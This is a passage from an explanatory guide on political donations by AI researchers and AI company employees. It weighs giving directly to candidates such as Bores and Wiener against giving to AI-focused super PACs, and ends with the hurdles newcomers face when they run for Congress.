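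The analyst also compared giving to Bores with other uses of the money. He guessed that training programmes spend $500,000 to $1 million for each person they bring into AI governance. At that rate, the $8.5 million implied by his estimate would pay for about ten careers, which he thought worth less than Bores's seat. The George Washington University group took a few thousand dollars and its organisers' time, and its founder credits it with changing three careers. Even if the founder's count is far too high, student groups may be much cheaper than the alternatives the analyst considered.

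Bores lost by about 5,000 votes after AI-affiliated groups had spent nearly $30 million on the race, according to The Information. His loss doesn't refute the estimate, since the analyst had given him a one-in-five chance of winning. At $300 a vote, closing the gap would have taken $1.5 million. If all the money had come on the first day, $600,000 would have been enough, or about 170 more people giving $3,500 each.

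The real price per vote was probably higher. Tom Smith's figure of about four votes for a $3,500 gift in June comes to $875 a vote, and at that price 5,000 votes would have cost $4.4 million. The analyst had expected the industry's super PAC to spend around $2 million if Bores's fundraising drew it in, but it spent $6 million against him. Each side's advertising makes the other's less effective, so a donor who expects a super PAC to join a race should assume a price well above $300 a vote.

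### Early money in primaries

Political scientists generally find that money matters little in general elections, because most districts lean heavily towards one party. But Bonica (2016), in *Professional Networks, Early Fundraising, and Electoral Success*, found that the candidate who raised the most money won 79% of contested congressional primaries. A model based on the candidates' education, occupation, experience in office, ideology and district predicted the winner only 58% of the time.

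Donors prefer candidates who already look likely to win, so this doesn't show that money wins primaries. *Money's Not Enough* (2022), from the Institute for Free Speech, makes this argument about House incumbents, who raised an average of $2.7 million in the 2020 cycle against about $400,000 for their challengers, and who won 96% of their races. The institute, which opposes limits on political money, thinks name recognition and existing supporters explain both the fundraising and the victories. A candidate in an open primary can have the same advantages on a smaller scale.

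Bonica's findings on lawyers are better evidence that early money itself helps. Lawyers running for the House between 2010 and 2014 raised an average of $96,098 in their first 90 days, more than twice the $44,012 that other candidates raised, and a disproportionate share came from fellow lawyers. Voters don't seem to like lawyers, and in one experiment they rated candidates lower for having a legal background. Yet lawyers win more often than other candidates, which Bonica attributes to their having colleagues who can fund the first months of a campaign. Employees of AI companies may now be able to do the same for candidates they like.

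Early fundraising totals also influence people who haven't donated. Niskanen Center's *How the money chase governs our elections* describes a candidate's first fundraising report as a first impression that shapes what rivals, journalists and later donors expect. According to an account of the 2006 campaign quoted by Bonica, the Democrats' House campaign committee judged candidates almost entirely by how much they had raised and shut out those who had raised too little.

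AI safety donors mostly live outside the districts they give to. That used to be a drawback, because money from inside the district was the best early predictor of a newcomer's success. But in House races from 2016 to 2020, newcomers who raised more early money from outside their districts were more likely to win their primaries. Still, outside money doesn't guarantee a win. Carrick Flynn lost in 2022 even though about 90% of the money in his race supported him.

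The evidence supports the analyst's view that early gifts are worth more than late ones, but none of it measures how much more. He based his multiplier of 2 to 2.5 on estimates from political operatives, which ranged from 2 to 4. He chose the low end because operatives have a reason to tell donors to give early.

### What donors get from Congress

Donors may also hope that a grateful legislator will listen to them. Kalla and Broockman tested part of this idea in summer 2013 with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to pass a bill banning a chemical. In each of 191 House districts, the group found around a dozen members who had donated to political campaigns and were willing to meet with their representative's office. All the representatives belonged to the same party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill.

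The researchers grouped similar offices into 64 sets, nearly all of three, and picked one office at random from each set. The scheduler in that office got an emailed request for a meeting with "local campaign donors". Schedulers in the other offices got the same email with "local constituents" instead. The emails didn't include the names of the campaigns the donors had supported.

| Who agreed to meet them | Described as donors (64 offices) | Described as constituents (127 offices) |
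|---|---|---|
| The member or the chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official, including the legislative director | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Donors were thus no more likely to get a meeting, but they were three to five times as likely to get one with someone senior. Only eight offices offered donors a meeting with the member or the chief of staff, and only three offered constituents one, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

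The experiment measured access, not votes. The House never voted on the bill, and only nine representatives cosponsored it during the study, the same share in each group. Kalla and Broockman say nine is too few to tell whether the meetings changed anything. The word "donors" may also have made CREDO look more serious about the bill.

Research on whether contributions change policy mostly finds little or no effect. Kalla and Broockman cite a 2003 survey by Ansolabehere and colleagues in which more than three quarters of the studies were inconclusive or contradicted the idea that contributions influence policy. The effect is hard to measure because donors choose whom to support. If they give to legislators who already agree with them, money will seem to buy votes when it doesn't. If they give to doubtful legislators to win them over, the money can change votes even though it seems to have no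 effect.

Scott Wiener had made powerful enemies by sponsoring AI safety bills in California, and the analyst thought legislators would be more willing to pick such fights if they knew that people who cared about the issue would support them afterwards. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The best-supported benefit to a donor is a meeting with someone more senior, possibly even in offices they never donated to. Donors should not mention money and a vote together when they ask for the meeting, because trading one for the other is a crime.

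### Who gave in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic employees were the largest group of AI donors to candidates. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from them by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000. Donations averaged over $12,500 per donor, so about 70 people gave. The median donor gave $6,500 in total, but the three biggest raised the average by giving more than $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000 across many campaigns. OpenAI employees made 162 donations worth more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors seemed to work on AI safety.

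In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, Pho and Waldron (2026) analysed filings up to June 2026 for Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. They counted the people who had given directly to Bores and Wiener:

| Employees of | Gave to Bores | Gave to Wiener |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $254,000 from 45 people | $200,000 from 34 people |
| OpenAI | $86,000 from 16 people | $93,000 from 17 people |
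| Google DeepMind | no figure | about $19,000 from 4 people |

At $300 a vote, the $254,000 from Anthropic employees would have gained Bores about 850 votes, or 2,100 if it had all arrived on his first day. Both estimates are too high because some of the money was for a general election he never reached. Although the employees were among his most generous supporters, their donations couldn't have closed the 5,000-vote gap.

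Later filings in Transformer's running tracker show that Anthropic employees also gave $191,863 to Manny Rutinel, a Democrat running for the House in Colorado, and $63,000 to Mallory McMorrow, who sought a Senate seat in Michigan. By then, they had given $263,000 to Bores and $202,199 to Wiener.

Alex Turner, who resigned from DeepMind in July over its work for the Pentagon, told Mission Local that he donated partly because no law requires AI companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the federal government. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, said that people with such rare skills are in a position to disagree with their employers. The donors who worked at OpenAI openly disagreed with theirs, since the company's president, Greg Brockman, was funding the super PAC that opposed Bores.

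Transformer argues that these direct gifts could matter more than their size suggests, because a campaign can spend them on staff, rallies and messages it chooses. A clumsy super PAC advertisement can hurt the candidate it was meant to help. A Transformer reader replied that AI super PACs had spent $25 million, so direct money would have to be roughly 20 times as effective to have the same influence. The actual ratio is 28 to one, and nobody has shown that direct money is nearly that much more effective. Transformer discloses that its main donor is Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose employees also gave to Bores and Wiener.

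In *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, Beale (2026) reported that employees gave to candidates and committees in the state while legislators were considering new AI safety rules that could bind Anthropic. Neither outsiders nor the legislators who receive the money can tell whether such donors want stricter rules for everyone or rules that suit their employer.

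### The public record and government jobs

Anyone considering a federal job should think about how a donation will look to the people hiring. The law forbids political discrimination in civil service jobs, but not in appointments that the president's team controls. The analyst believed that the Trump administration was breaking the law by testing applicants' loyalty, and thought it probably checked donations for some roles.

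He tried to weigh this risk against the benefit of giving. He assumed that someone who gave the maximum to Bores would also give to a few similar candidates over the years, and that these donations together would raise the chance of electing somebody like Bores by 0.2 percentage points. He estimated a 50% chance that an administration would screen job applicants by their donations. If it did, he thought a donation would keep a technical researcher from getting the job 20% of the time and a policy researcher 40% of the time.

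The answer then depends on how likely donors are to ever seek a government job and how much good they would do there, as a fraction of what Bores would do in the House. Donors have to guess both numbers. A technical researcher should give if their product is less than 2%, and a policy researcher should give if it is less than 1%.

If a technical researcher has a 10% chance of seeking such a job and would do 3% as much good in it as Bores, their score is 0.3% and they should give. A policy researcher with a 50% chance who would do 2% as much good scores 1%, which is at the limit. But if votes cost ten times what the analyst assumed, both limits fall tenfold and the technical researcher should keep the money.

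Small donations have the worst balance of benefit and risk, because a $250 gift puts the donor on the public record just as a $7,000 gift does, but provides about a twenty-eighth of the benefit. The analyst advised most researchers with no history of giving to Democrats to give a lot or nothing. He was readier to recommend giving again to people who already had such gifts on record, because most of the downside already applied to them. He estimated a 1–2% risk that a gift to a Democrat would keep a green card holder from getting citizenship.

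One commenter thought all of this was paranoid, because hardly anyone looks up a stranger's donations and people forgive much worse. JD Vance, the commenter noted, once called Trump an idiot and still became his vice president. But Vance had far more to offer Trump than a junior applicant has to offer an agency, and an agency can reject an applicant without giving a reason. Donations are also easier to look up now that Transformer's tracker lists AI company employees by name, with their job titles, the candidates they supported and links to the filings. The records also contain mistakes. One person appeared as an OpenAI employee on $17,500 of donations after leaving for Anthropic in 2024.

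### Giving mostly to one party

Transformer's tracker, which covers only races with some connection to AI, includes about $780,000 in gifts from Anthropic employees to candidates, all of them Democrats. It also includes $274,451 from Google employees, of which 7% went to Republicans, almost entirely to Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

Donors usually reply that they support whoever takes AI safety seriously, and that every candidate who made it a major focus was a Democrat. That is a fair defence of any one gift, since a single $7,000 donation to Bores will hardly change how Republicans see AI safety. But hundreds of similar gifts from one company might, and individual donors have little reason to take that into account.

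Critics have already used this kind of record. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats before firm’s federal AI vendor list* tied the company to its backers' politics, though most of the company's rank-and-file donors had no part in those gifts. Researchers who want to meet with Republican offices can expect staff to have seen such headlines.

The obvious remedy is to support Republicans as well. The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, suggests Republican candidates to donors who ask, but the candidates can be hard to assess. A reader who looked into Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota found that he had mentioned biological risks from AI but said little else about safety, and that he wanted America to lead in military AI.

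Giving to Republicans can also look cynical. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Brown gave $250,000 to a super PAC for Senate Republicans and $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. Shultz links the timing to Anthropic's attempts to win over the Trump administration. Because Brown had not given to Republican candidates before, the change was easy to read as corporate strategy.

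People who meet Republican staff, or expect to, can limit the damage by leaving the giving to colleagues who will never meet them. This won't help an organisation whose employees nearly all give to the same party, because a journalist can add up their donations.

### Giving against an incumbent

Wiener entered the race for San Francisco's House seat on 22 October 2025, before Nancy Pelosi, who held it, had said whether she would run again. She was a former speaker with many allies, and had urged California's governor to veto Wiener's first major AI safety bill. Donors had to decide whether to help him before they knew whether that meant opposing her.

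The same analyst put the chance that Pelosi would retire at 60%. He gave Wiener a 45% chance of winning if she did and 10% if she didn't, or about 30% overall. He estimated that giving to Wiener immediately was about 75% as good as giving to Bores on his first day. He thought early money would help Wiener more than later money, and that a strong fundraising total might make Pelosi slightly more likely to retire. Even if she stayed, he thought a donation to Wiener would be about 30% as good as one to Bores.

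He made an exception for lobbyists and others in federal policy jobs, whose work might suffer if they opposed a powerful member, and suggested that they wait. Pelosi announced her retirement on 6 November, so people who took this advice waited about two weeks and avoided the risk entirely. The timing was lucky, but the advice was sensible anyway, because someone who depends on good relations with Congress can let others give first. An engineer who will never need a favour from the incumbent loses little by giving early.

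### Relying on a few recommenders

Few AI researchers know enough about New York or Colorado politics to choose candidates themselves, so many follow someone else's advice. In Transformer's tracker, 84% of Anthropic employees' gifts to candidates went to Bores, Wiener and Rutinel. The analyst had urged readers to give to Bores and Wiener within hours of their announcements, and he wrote the case for Wiener in less than a day.

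He apologised for expecting people to decide whether to give $7,000 on the same day they first heard of a candidate. He told anyone who felt rushed to wait, though he thought waiting would make their gift about 20% less effective. He also published his assumptions and asked readers for objections, which few political fundraisers do.

Readers still couldn't check some of his claims. He called Bores the best political opportunity available by a factor of two or three, but said he couldn't describe most of the alternatives because they were sensitive. Another writer's guide for donors then recommended Bores and Wiener and referred readers to the first writer's posts for the reasons. A donor who read both might have thought the endorsements were independent, though they relied mainly on the same analysis.

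A second person should make an independent estimate before donors commit to the next set of candidates, ideally starting with the price of a vote. Everyone who used the figure of $300 per vote in 2025 got it from one man's intuition, and it can now be tested against the spending reports and results of the 2026 primaries.

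## Giving through super PACs and political nonprofits

A donor can give a House candidate at most $7,000 but can give a super PAC any amount. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000 to super PACs that favour AI regulation, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. To give that much directly, he would have had to split it among more than 70 candidates.

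Few researchers can give half a million dollars, but super PACs also accept small donations. Anyone who can afford more than one or two maximum contributions to candidates has to decide whether to give the next donation to another candidate or to a committee.

### What a donor gains and gives up

A super PAC can spend in any state. Its staff can commission polls, test advertisements and move money away from a race that looks settled, which a researcher in Berkeley who has never been to North Carolina cannot do alone.

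Some donors also hope to influence politicians on whom the super PAC spends nothing. A legislator who expects the AI industry's allies to spend millions of dollars on attack ads may avoid the subject, and money on the other side may make speaking up less frightening. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, started giving for this reason. He thought crypto money had swayed most candidates' positions on regulation in 2024, and he didn't want AI companies to do the same.

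In return, the donor gives up control over how the money is spent. Public First, a super PAC that supports AI regulation, passes money to one affiliate that backs Democrats and another that backs Republicans. In the first quarter of 2026 it sent them $740,000 and $300,000 respectively, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The Republican affiliate later spent $857,426 on a challenger to Jared Moskowitz, a Democratic congressman in Florida. Someone who gave to Public First to help Democrats may have paid for part of that. Donors with a strong party preference can give to one of the affiliates instead, though they still won't choose the candidates.

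Super PACs also get less for their money. Federal law entitles candidates to a broadcaster's lowest rate in the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, while super PACs pay whatever the station can charge. Each extra advertisement is also worth less when a race already has many. Public First's network spent about $15 million on Alex Bores's primary in New York. At the $300 a vote that the analyst in the previous section assumed, this would have gained him 50,000 votes, more than half the expected turnout. He lost, so each vote must have cost many times more than that.

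Finally, voters may resent the money. In South Carolina, super PACs allied with the AI industry spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and built a website around the name. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes an advertisement by a group supporting Andrews, which claimed that data centres were "bankrolling" Graham's campaign. Graham lost by more than four points in a very Republican state. The super PACs' spending gave Andrews a good line of attack, but it may not have cost Graham the seat, because Republicans did very badly everywhere that night and Graham had said in a debate that "we need to build data centers".

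AI safety donors face the same danger when they spend in places where they don't live. Protect Our Future, the super PAC that backed Carrick Flynn, ran into it in Oregon in 2022.

### The Fairshake model

Both sides of the AI fight learned from the crypto industry. The industry raised more than $197 million for the 2024 elections and spent at least $133 million on federal races, according to The Intercept (2024). Its Fairshake super PAC publicly raised a huge sum, then used it to punish candidates who wanted strict regulation and reward friendly ones in both parties. Much of the reward money went to candidates who were certain to win, which cost little and gave them a reason to be grateful.

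A super PAC's threat to spend against legislators matters more than its advertisements, because it doesn't need to spend much once enough of them are afraid. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake took credit almost immediately, which gave other members of Congress reason to fear that it would target them too.

But some candidates the industry spent against have won. It spent $64 million in 2026 to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, and he returned. In Illinois it spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, who won the Senate primary and then the seat. Fortune (2026) reported that La Shawn Ford, who had supported state regulation of both AI and crypto, won his House primary despite nearly $2.5 million in Fairshake spending against him. White argues that the industry's leverage depends on legislators' fear of it, and that these losses have weakened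 that leverage considerably.

### Two networks with similar structures

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with a promise of $100 million, according to Fortune (2025). Its founders openly modelled it on Fairshake and hired one of the same strategists, as Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* notes. Public First started a few months later to counter it. Each network has a separate super PAC for each party, which lets it give Democrats and Republicans different messages.

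| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto | Former representatives Brad Carson (Democrat) and Chris Stewart (Republican) |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Other super PACs | Leading the Future; Building the Future, which supports data centres | Public First, which is bipartisan |
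| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic (to the nonprofit only), Dario Amodei |

Leading the Future says it supports candidates who want a national framework for AI that "creates American jobs and protects the safety of users, families, and communities". Its leaders also argue that America must develop AI quickly to stay ahead of China. Public First Action says its purpose is to "advance an AI Policy agenda supporting safeguards". When Anthropic announced its gift to Public First Action, it praised the group for opposing "federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards" (quoted in WYSU, 2026).

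Both networks say they would accept a federal law, so their stated positions are closer than their advertising suggests. They disagree about how strict the law should be and whether it should override state laws. Public First also accuses Leading the Future of wanting no real regulation. Leading the Future responded to a similar criticism in October by saying that any AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate, so people serious about safety should build a broad coalition.

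Both networks have spent more supporting one party than the other. Leading the Future's committees had spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. They had also spent $8.2 million opposing one Democrat, Bores, and nothing opposing any Republican. Public First's network had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $4.7 million supporting Republicans by July, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. Because about three quarters of that money went to one party, giving to Public First may not keep a researcher from looking partisan.

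The networks differ more in how many people fund them. Andreessen and Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million to Leading the Future. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. These four people supplied $75 million of the $80.8 million the network reported raising. Relying on so few donors is risky. Brockman dropped plans to give a second $25 million, partly because OpenAI's own staff revolted.

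### Money from Anthropic and from researchers

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 but barred the group from using it to influence federal elections. Journalists widely reported that the money would pay for election advertising, and neither Anthropic nor the group corrected them. Anthropic confirmed the restriction only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.

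The misunderstanding was useful while it lasted, because politicians who thought Anthropic was ready to spend millions defending them had less to fear from the industry, and other donors had a reason to join. After the restriction became known, Transformer called the group "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger".

Even so, restricted money can help a campaign indirectly. Lawyers usually interpret the limit on a 501(c)(4)'s campaigning as less than half of its spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $20 million on educating the public, it can spend almost $20 million from other donors on elections within that limit. Issue advertising also comes close to campaigning. The group ran an advertisement saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Because the advertisement didn't tell anyone how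 to vote, the IRS doesn't necessarily count it as political activity.

Anthropic's employees could give to super PACs as individuals. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First in May and that five other employees together gave more than $2 million. That is nearly four times what Transformer's tracker shows all Anthropic employees giving directly to candidates. Someone at Google DeepMind gave another $250,000.

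Smaller gifts came from people at other companies and from independent researchers. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists these among the donors to Jobs and Democracy:

| Donor | Employer in the filing | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | $100,000 |
| Girish Sastry | Self-employed | $75,000 |
| Todor Markov | Meta Superintelligence Labs | $50,000 |
| Steven Adler | Clear-Eyed AI | $10,000 |

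Cohen said he gave his $500,000 to counteract as much of the AI industry's political spending as he could, and that Leading the Future had particularly motivated him. Eliosoff was also reacting to the other side, so Leading the Future may have prompted donors to give a good deal of money to its opponents.

By the summer, donors could also give to Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support. The group raised $11.7 million between its super PAC and its nonprofit. It opposes some Democrats, and other Democrats have warned that this could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate AI.

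Another risk is illegal coordination between a super PAC and a campaign. A watchdog group said Dream NYC, a super PAC in New York, had ties to Bores's campaign that were close enough to raise this concern, but the FEC had too few commissioners to act on such a complaint. A donor can still ask who runs a committee, and has reason to be wary if those people recently worked for the candidate.

### Claimed totals and reported spending

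Both networks announced fundraising totals much larger than their super PACs' spending. In April, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). CNBC (2026) added the groups' own figures and got more than $200 million. By then, the two networks had spent about $44 million on House and Senate candidates.

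| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What the network says it raised | More than $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by June 2026 |
| What its super PACs reported spending on federal candidates | $37.6 million | About $26 million |

The second row comes from trackers that compile FEC filings. Public First's figure combines $18.5 million from Jobs and Democracy with $7.4 million from Defending Our Values, which appears in Citation Needed's profile of the network. Public First says it spent more than $63 million over the whole cycle. The difference could be the nonprofit's issue advertising, lobbying and salaries, which the super PACs would not report. Leading the Future likewise sent money to its own nonprofit and to a state committee in Florida, and ended the cycle with just over $20 million unspent.

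Super PACs' filings are a better guide to their influence on elections than their fundraising announcements, because they have to report large expenditures within a day or two and name the candidate each one was meant to help or hurt. Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complains that crypto and AI super PACs often boast to the media about how much money they have, which a group would have good reason to do if it wanted to frighten legislators.

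The filings also show that spending was more even than people expected in spring, when Public First's super PACs had reported spending only $3.5 million and Leading the Future had more than $50 million in the bank. By the end, Leading the Future had outspent Public First by a ratio of less than 1.5 to 1. Rouhandeh's late October count, which covered a slightly different set of groups, found nearly the same ratio, with $29 million for the industry's side and $21 million for its critics.

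### How to read the November results

Public First claims to have won 10 of its 17 races, and Fairshake claims 86 of 93. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that Tomorrow Together, a smaller committee that supports regulating AI and data centres, won all six of its races. These numbers mean little without accounting for how easy each race was to win.

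White's *Election results* separates competitive races from safe ones in the records of the crypto and AI super PACs. It counts a general election as competitive if forecasters called it a toss-up or said it only leaned towards one party, and as safe if they rated it likely or solid. The crypto super PAC Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Its record was therefore about 56% in the races where money could matter, but the safe seats raised its overall record above 90%.

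Crypto and AI super PACs spent about $512,000 to support Gottheimer, who won in a district that forecasters rated solidly Democratic. In a raw count of wins, his victory counts as much as one in a toss-up district, so a super PAC can easily add to its win count by backing candidates in safe seats.

Counting races can also hide expensive failures. White looked at earlier primaries for 88 seats and found that the super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91%. But only 72% of the money had gone to the winning side, because the super PACs lost some of the races they spent the most on.

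The AI super PACs made few bets in close general elections. Sledge found shortly before the election that such races had received only 5% of their direct spending. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, listed the most competitive races, including these:

| Race | Network and candidate | Spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future for Darline Graham (R) | $4,801,981 | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
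| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (R) | $590,428 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $259,574 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida, 25th District | Public First for Scott Singer (R) | $857,426 | Lost, 46.4% to 51.5% |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,485 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Leading the Future backed the winner in one of its three races here, but spent 95% of its money on candidates who lost. Public First backed the winner in one of its two races and spent 76% of its money on the candidate who lost. Public First nevertheless called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan.

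Party explains these results better than AI does. The three Republicans who faced Democrats lost, and the one Democrat won. Ricketts won, but his main opponent was an independent. The morning after the election, when Hashim (2026) wrote *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Democrats were on course for as many as 261 House seats and 56 Senate seats. He didn't think AI had decided many people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In a poll that Hiscott and Hendrycks cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but larger shares said the same of corruption and the cost of living.

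The wave also made anyone who had backed Democrats look good at picking candidates. In *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, Yglesias (2026), a political writer who recommends candidates to his readers each cycle, reported that most of his choices had won. But he warned that the results were a poor test of his judgment because the country had turned out more than four points more Democratic than public polling implied. Few super PACs have been as cautious about their own results.

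Leading the Future's clearest success was the primary defeat of Bores, whom it spent more to oppose than it spent on any other candidate. What the industry gained is less clear, because Micah Lasher, who beat him, also campaigned on AI safety. By October, even OpenAI's Sam Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

A super PAC could learn more about whether its advertising works from a few experiments than from its record. It could advertise in a randomly chosen subset of similar districts or media markets and compare the results with those in the others. It could also publish its targets and expected margins before the election. Donors who give six figures are in a good position to ask it to do both.

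### Anonymous donors

Public First Action asks AI companies to be more open but keeps most of its own donors secret. By April it had passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors other than Anthropic to its super PACs. Transformer found this hard to reconcile with the group's listing of "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, and with a community that prides itself on candour.

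The share of money from anonymous donors did not shrink. By the end of September, Jobs and Democracy had raised $20.7 million, about three quarters of it ($15.4 million) from Public First Action.

Cohen, whose own gift was public, told Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". It is common in Washington, but that's a weak defence for a group that argues an industry's standard practice isn't good enough. Transformer argues more convincingly that someone can consistently care more about disclosure by AI companies, which is supposed to prevent accidents that could hurt huge numbers of people, than about disclosure by donors, which is supposed to prevent corruption. Researchers may also have good reason to stay anonymous if they hope to work in government or if their employer supports the other side.

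That last reason is more persuasive for a $5,000 gift than for a $1 million one, because the public has a stronger interest in knowing who the largest donors are. Leike and Cohen gave large sums under their own names. Others who can afford to do the same could give directly to the super PAC, which would also make it harder for opponents to suggest that the group has something to hide.

Leading the Future is more open about its donors, though not completely. Transformer reports that it discloses all the donors to its main super PAC, but Citation Needed argues that moving money among several committees and a nonprofit obscures where it came from. The Brockmans say they gave in a personal capacity, which lets OpenAI maintain that it is staying out of the midterms. Perplexity, an AI company, may not give to super PACs because it is a federal contractor, but it contributed $100,000 through a legally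 separate entity.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

Critics also suspect that Public First serves Anthropic, which sells AI models. Rules that suit Anthropic could hurt its competitors. Safety testing, for example, costs money, and a large company that already does it could meet a legal requirement more easily than a start-up could. White told WYSU that the fight between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

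Anthropic's stated reason was that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI regulation and that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". A company can sincerely want a law that also serves its own interests. The accusation of self-interest applies at least as well to Leading the Future, whose main donors have billions of dollars invested in companies that regulation might slow down.

Citation Needed describes Public First's network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic. But according to Public First Action, Anthropic's $20 million was a quarter of the $80 million the group had raised by June, and none of Anthropic's money could go to elections. Axios reported that the company had given nothing more since February. But Anthropic employees supplied most of the $3.4 million that the Public First super PAC raised in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready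 for the midterms*.

Nobody outside Public First can say how much of the remaining election money came from people who own Anthropic shares. The group could answer the charge that it serves one company by publishing a list of its donors. Until it does, legislators who accept its help can expect to hear that charge.

### Advertisements that don't mention AI

Many of the advertisements these networks buy don't mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that AI super PACs were running such ads in the Texas primaries, including one for the Republican Chris Gober. In an earlier statement quoted by NOTUS, Leading the Future's leaders had promised to help candidates who understood what was at stake in AI to "elevate that message".

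Single-issue groups commonly run advertisements about other issues. An advertisement is meant to win votes, and talking about AI wastes money if voters care more about prices or immigration. The candidate also knows who paid for the advertisements, whatever they were about, and will probably take the group's call.

The drawback is that voters don't know the advertising is about AI. A member of Congress who won by campaigning on prices has no evidence that constituents want an AI law, or want to stop one, and may abandon the issue the first time a larger donor objects. Voters may also feel misled when they learn who was paying, and in South Carolina Graham's opponents made sure they learned it. An AI safety group has more to lose from this than the industry does, because it claims to represent what the public already wants. Public First Action's advertisement for Gottheimer at least told viewers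 that the subject was AI.

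## Running for office without a political record

Some AI safety researchers have run for Congress, but none is known to have won a seat. Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI governance, came second in an Oregon primary in 2022 after he and his supporters spent about $14 million. In 2026 an AI researcher in Massachusetts lost to a sitting congressman, and a court removed a Philadelphia computer scientist from the ballot. None of the three had held office, unlike Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who were already state legislators.

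### What a first campaign involves

A newcomer can challenge an incumbent, who will probably win, or wait for an open seat, which attracts experienced politicians. Representative Dwight Evans of Philadelphia announced his retirement in 2025. In Karl for Congress' *Thank you for your service, Mr Evans*, Karl Morris, a computer science professor at Temple University, told supporters that state and city officials would join the race and that the local party would pick a favourite. He was right. About a dozen people entered, and the Philadelphia Democratic Party endorsed Sharif Street, a state senator whose father had been mayor, according to City & State's *PA-3 Democratic primary tracker* (2026).

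A House member must be at least 25, have been a citizen for seven years and live in the state when elected. The Constitution doesn't require them to live in the district, but voters usually expect it and may care how recently a candidate arrived.

States set their own rules for getting on the ballot, and Pennsylvania required 1,000 valid signatures from Democrats in the district. Morris filed 1,406. Thelma Peake, a local voter, objected to 787 of them in her *Petition to Set Aside Nomination Petition* (2026). At the hearing, both sides agreed that fewer than 1,000 were valid. The Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (2026) ordered his name off the ballot on 31 March, seven weeks before the primary.

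His cushion of 406 signatures may not have been enough. If all the objections were sound, only 44% of his signatures counted and he would have needed to collect about 2,300. Some objections covered whole sheets because of who had collected them. Peake alleged that one collector was not a registered Democrat and that another was not registered at the address given. A campaign can avoid both problems by checking its volunteers against the voter roll before they start collecting.

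Shaun Griffith, a tax lawyer in the same race, represented himself in two courts and survived a challenge to his candidacy. He told City & State (2026) that the challenge left him less than a month to campaign without his candidacy in doubt.

The first money often comes from the candidate. Morris's campaign raised $53,492, including $33,718 of his own money and only $4,772 from other individuals, according to The Candidate, a site that compiles federal filings. Ballotpedia's *Pennsylvania's 3rd Congressional District election, 2026* shows that Street had raised $700,845 by the end of 2025. Parties and later donors judge newcomers by their early totals, so before announcing, a researcher should find out how much friends and colleagues will give. Donations from inside the district are worth counting separately because they show whether the candidate has support there.

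Local endorsements can reassure voters who have never heard of the candidate. More than a dozen unions endorsed Street. Ala Stanford, a physician who had never held elected office, had far fewer endorsements, but they included Evans and a former mayor. Someone who can't get a single local official or union leader to endorse them probably isn't ready to run.

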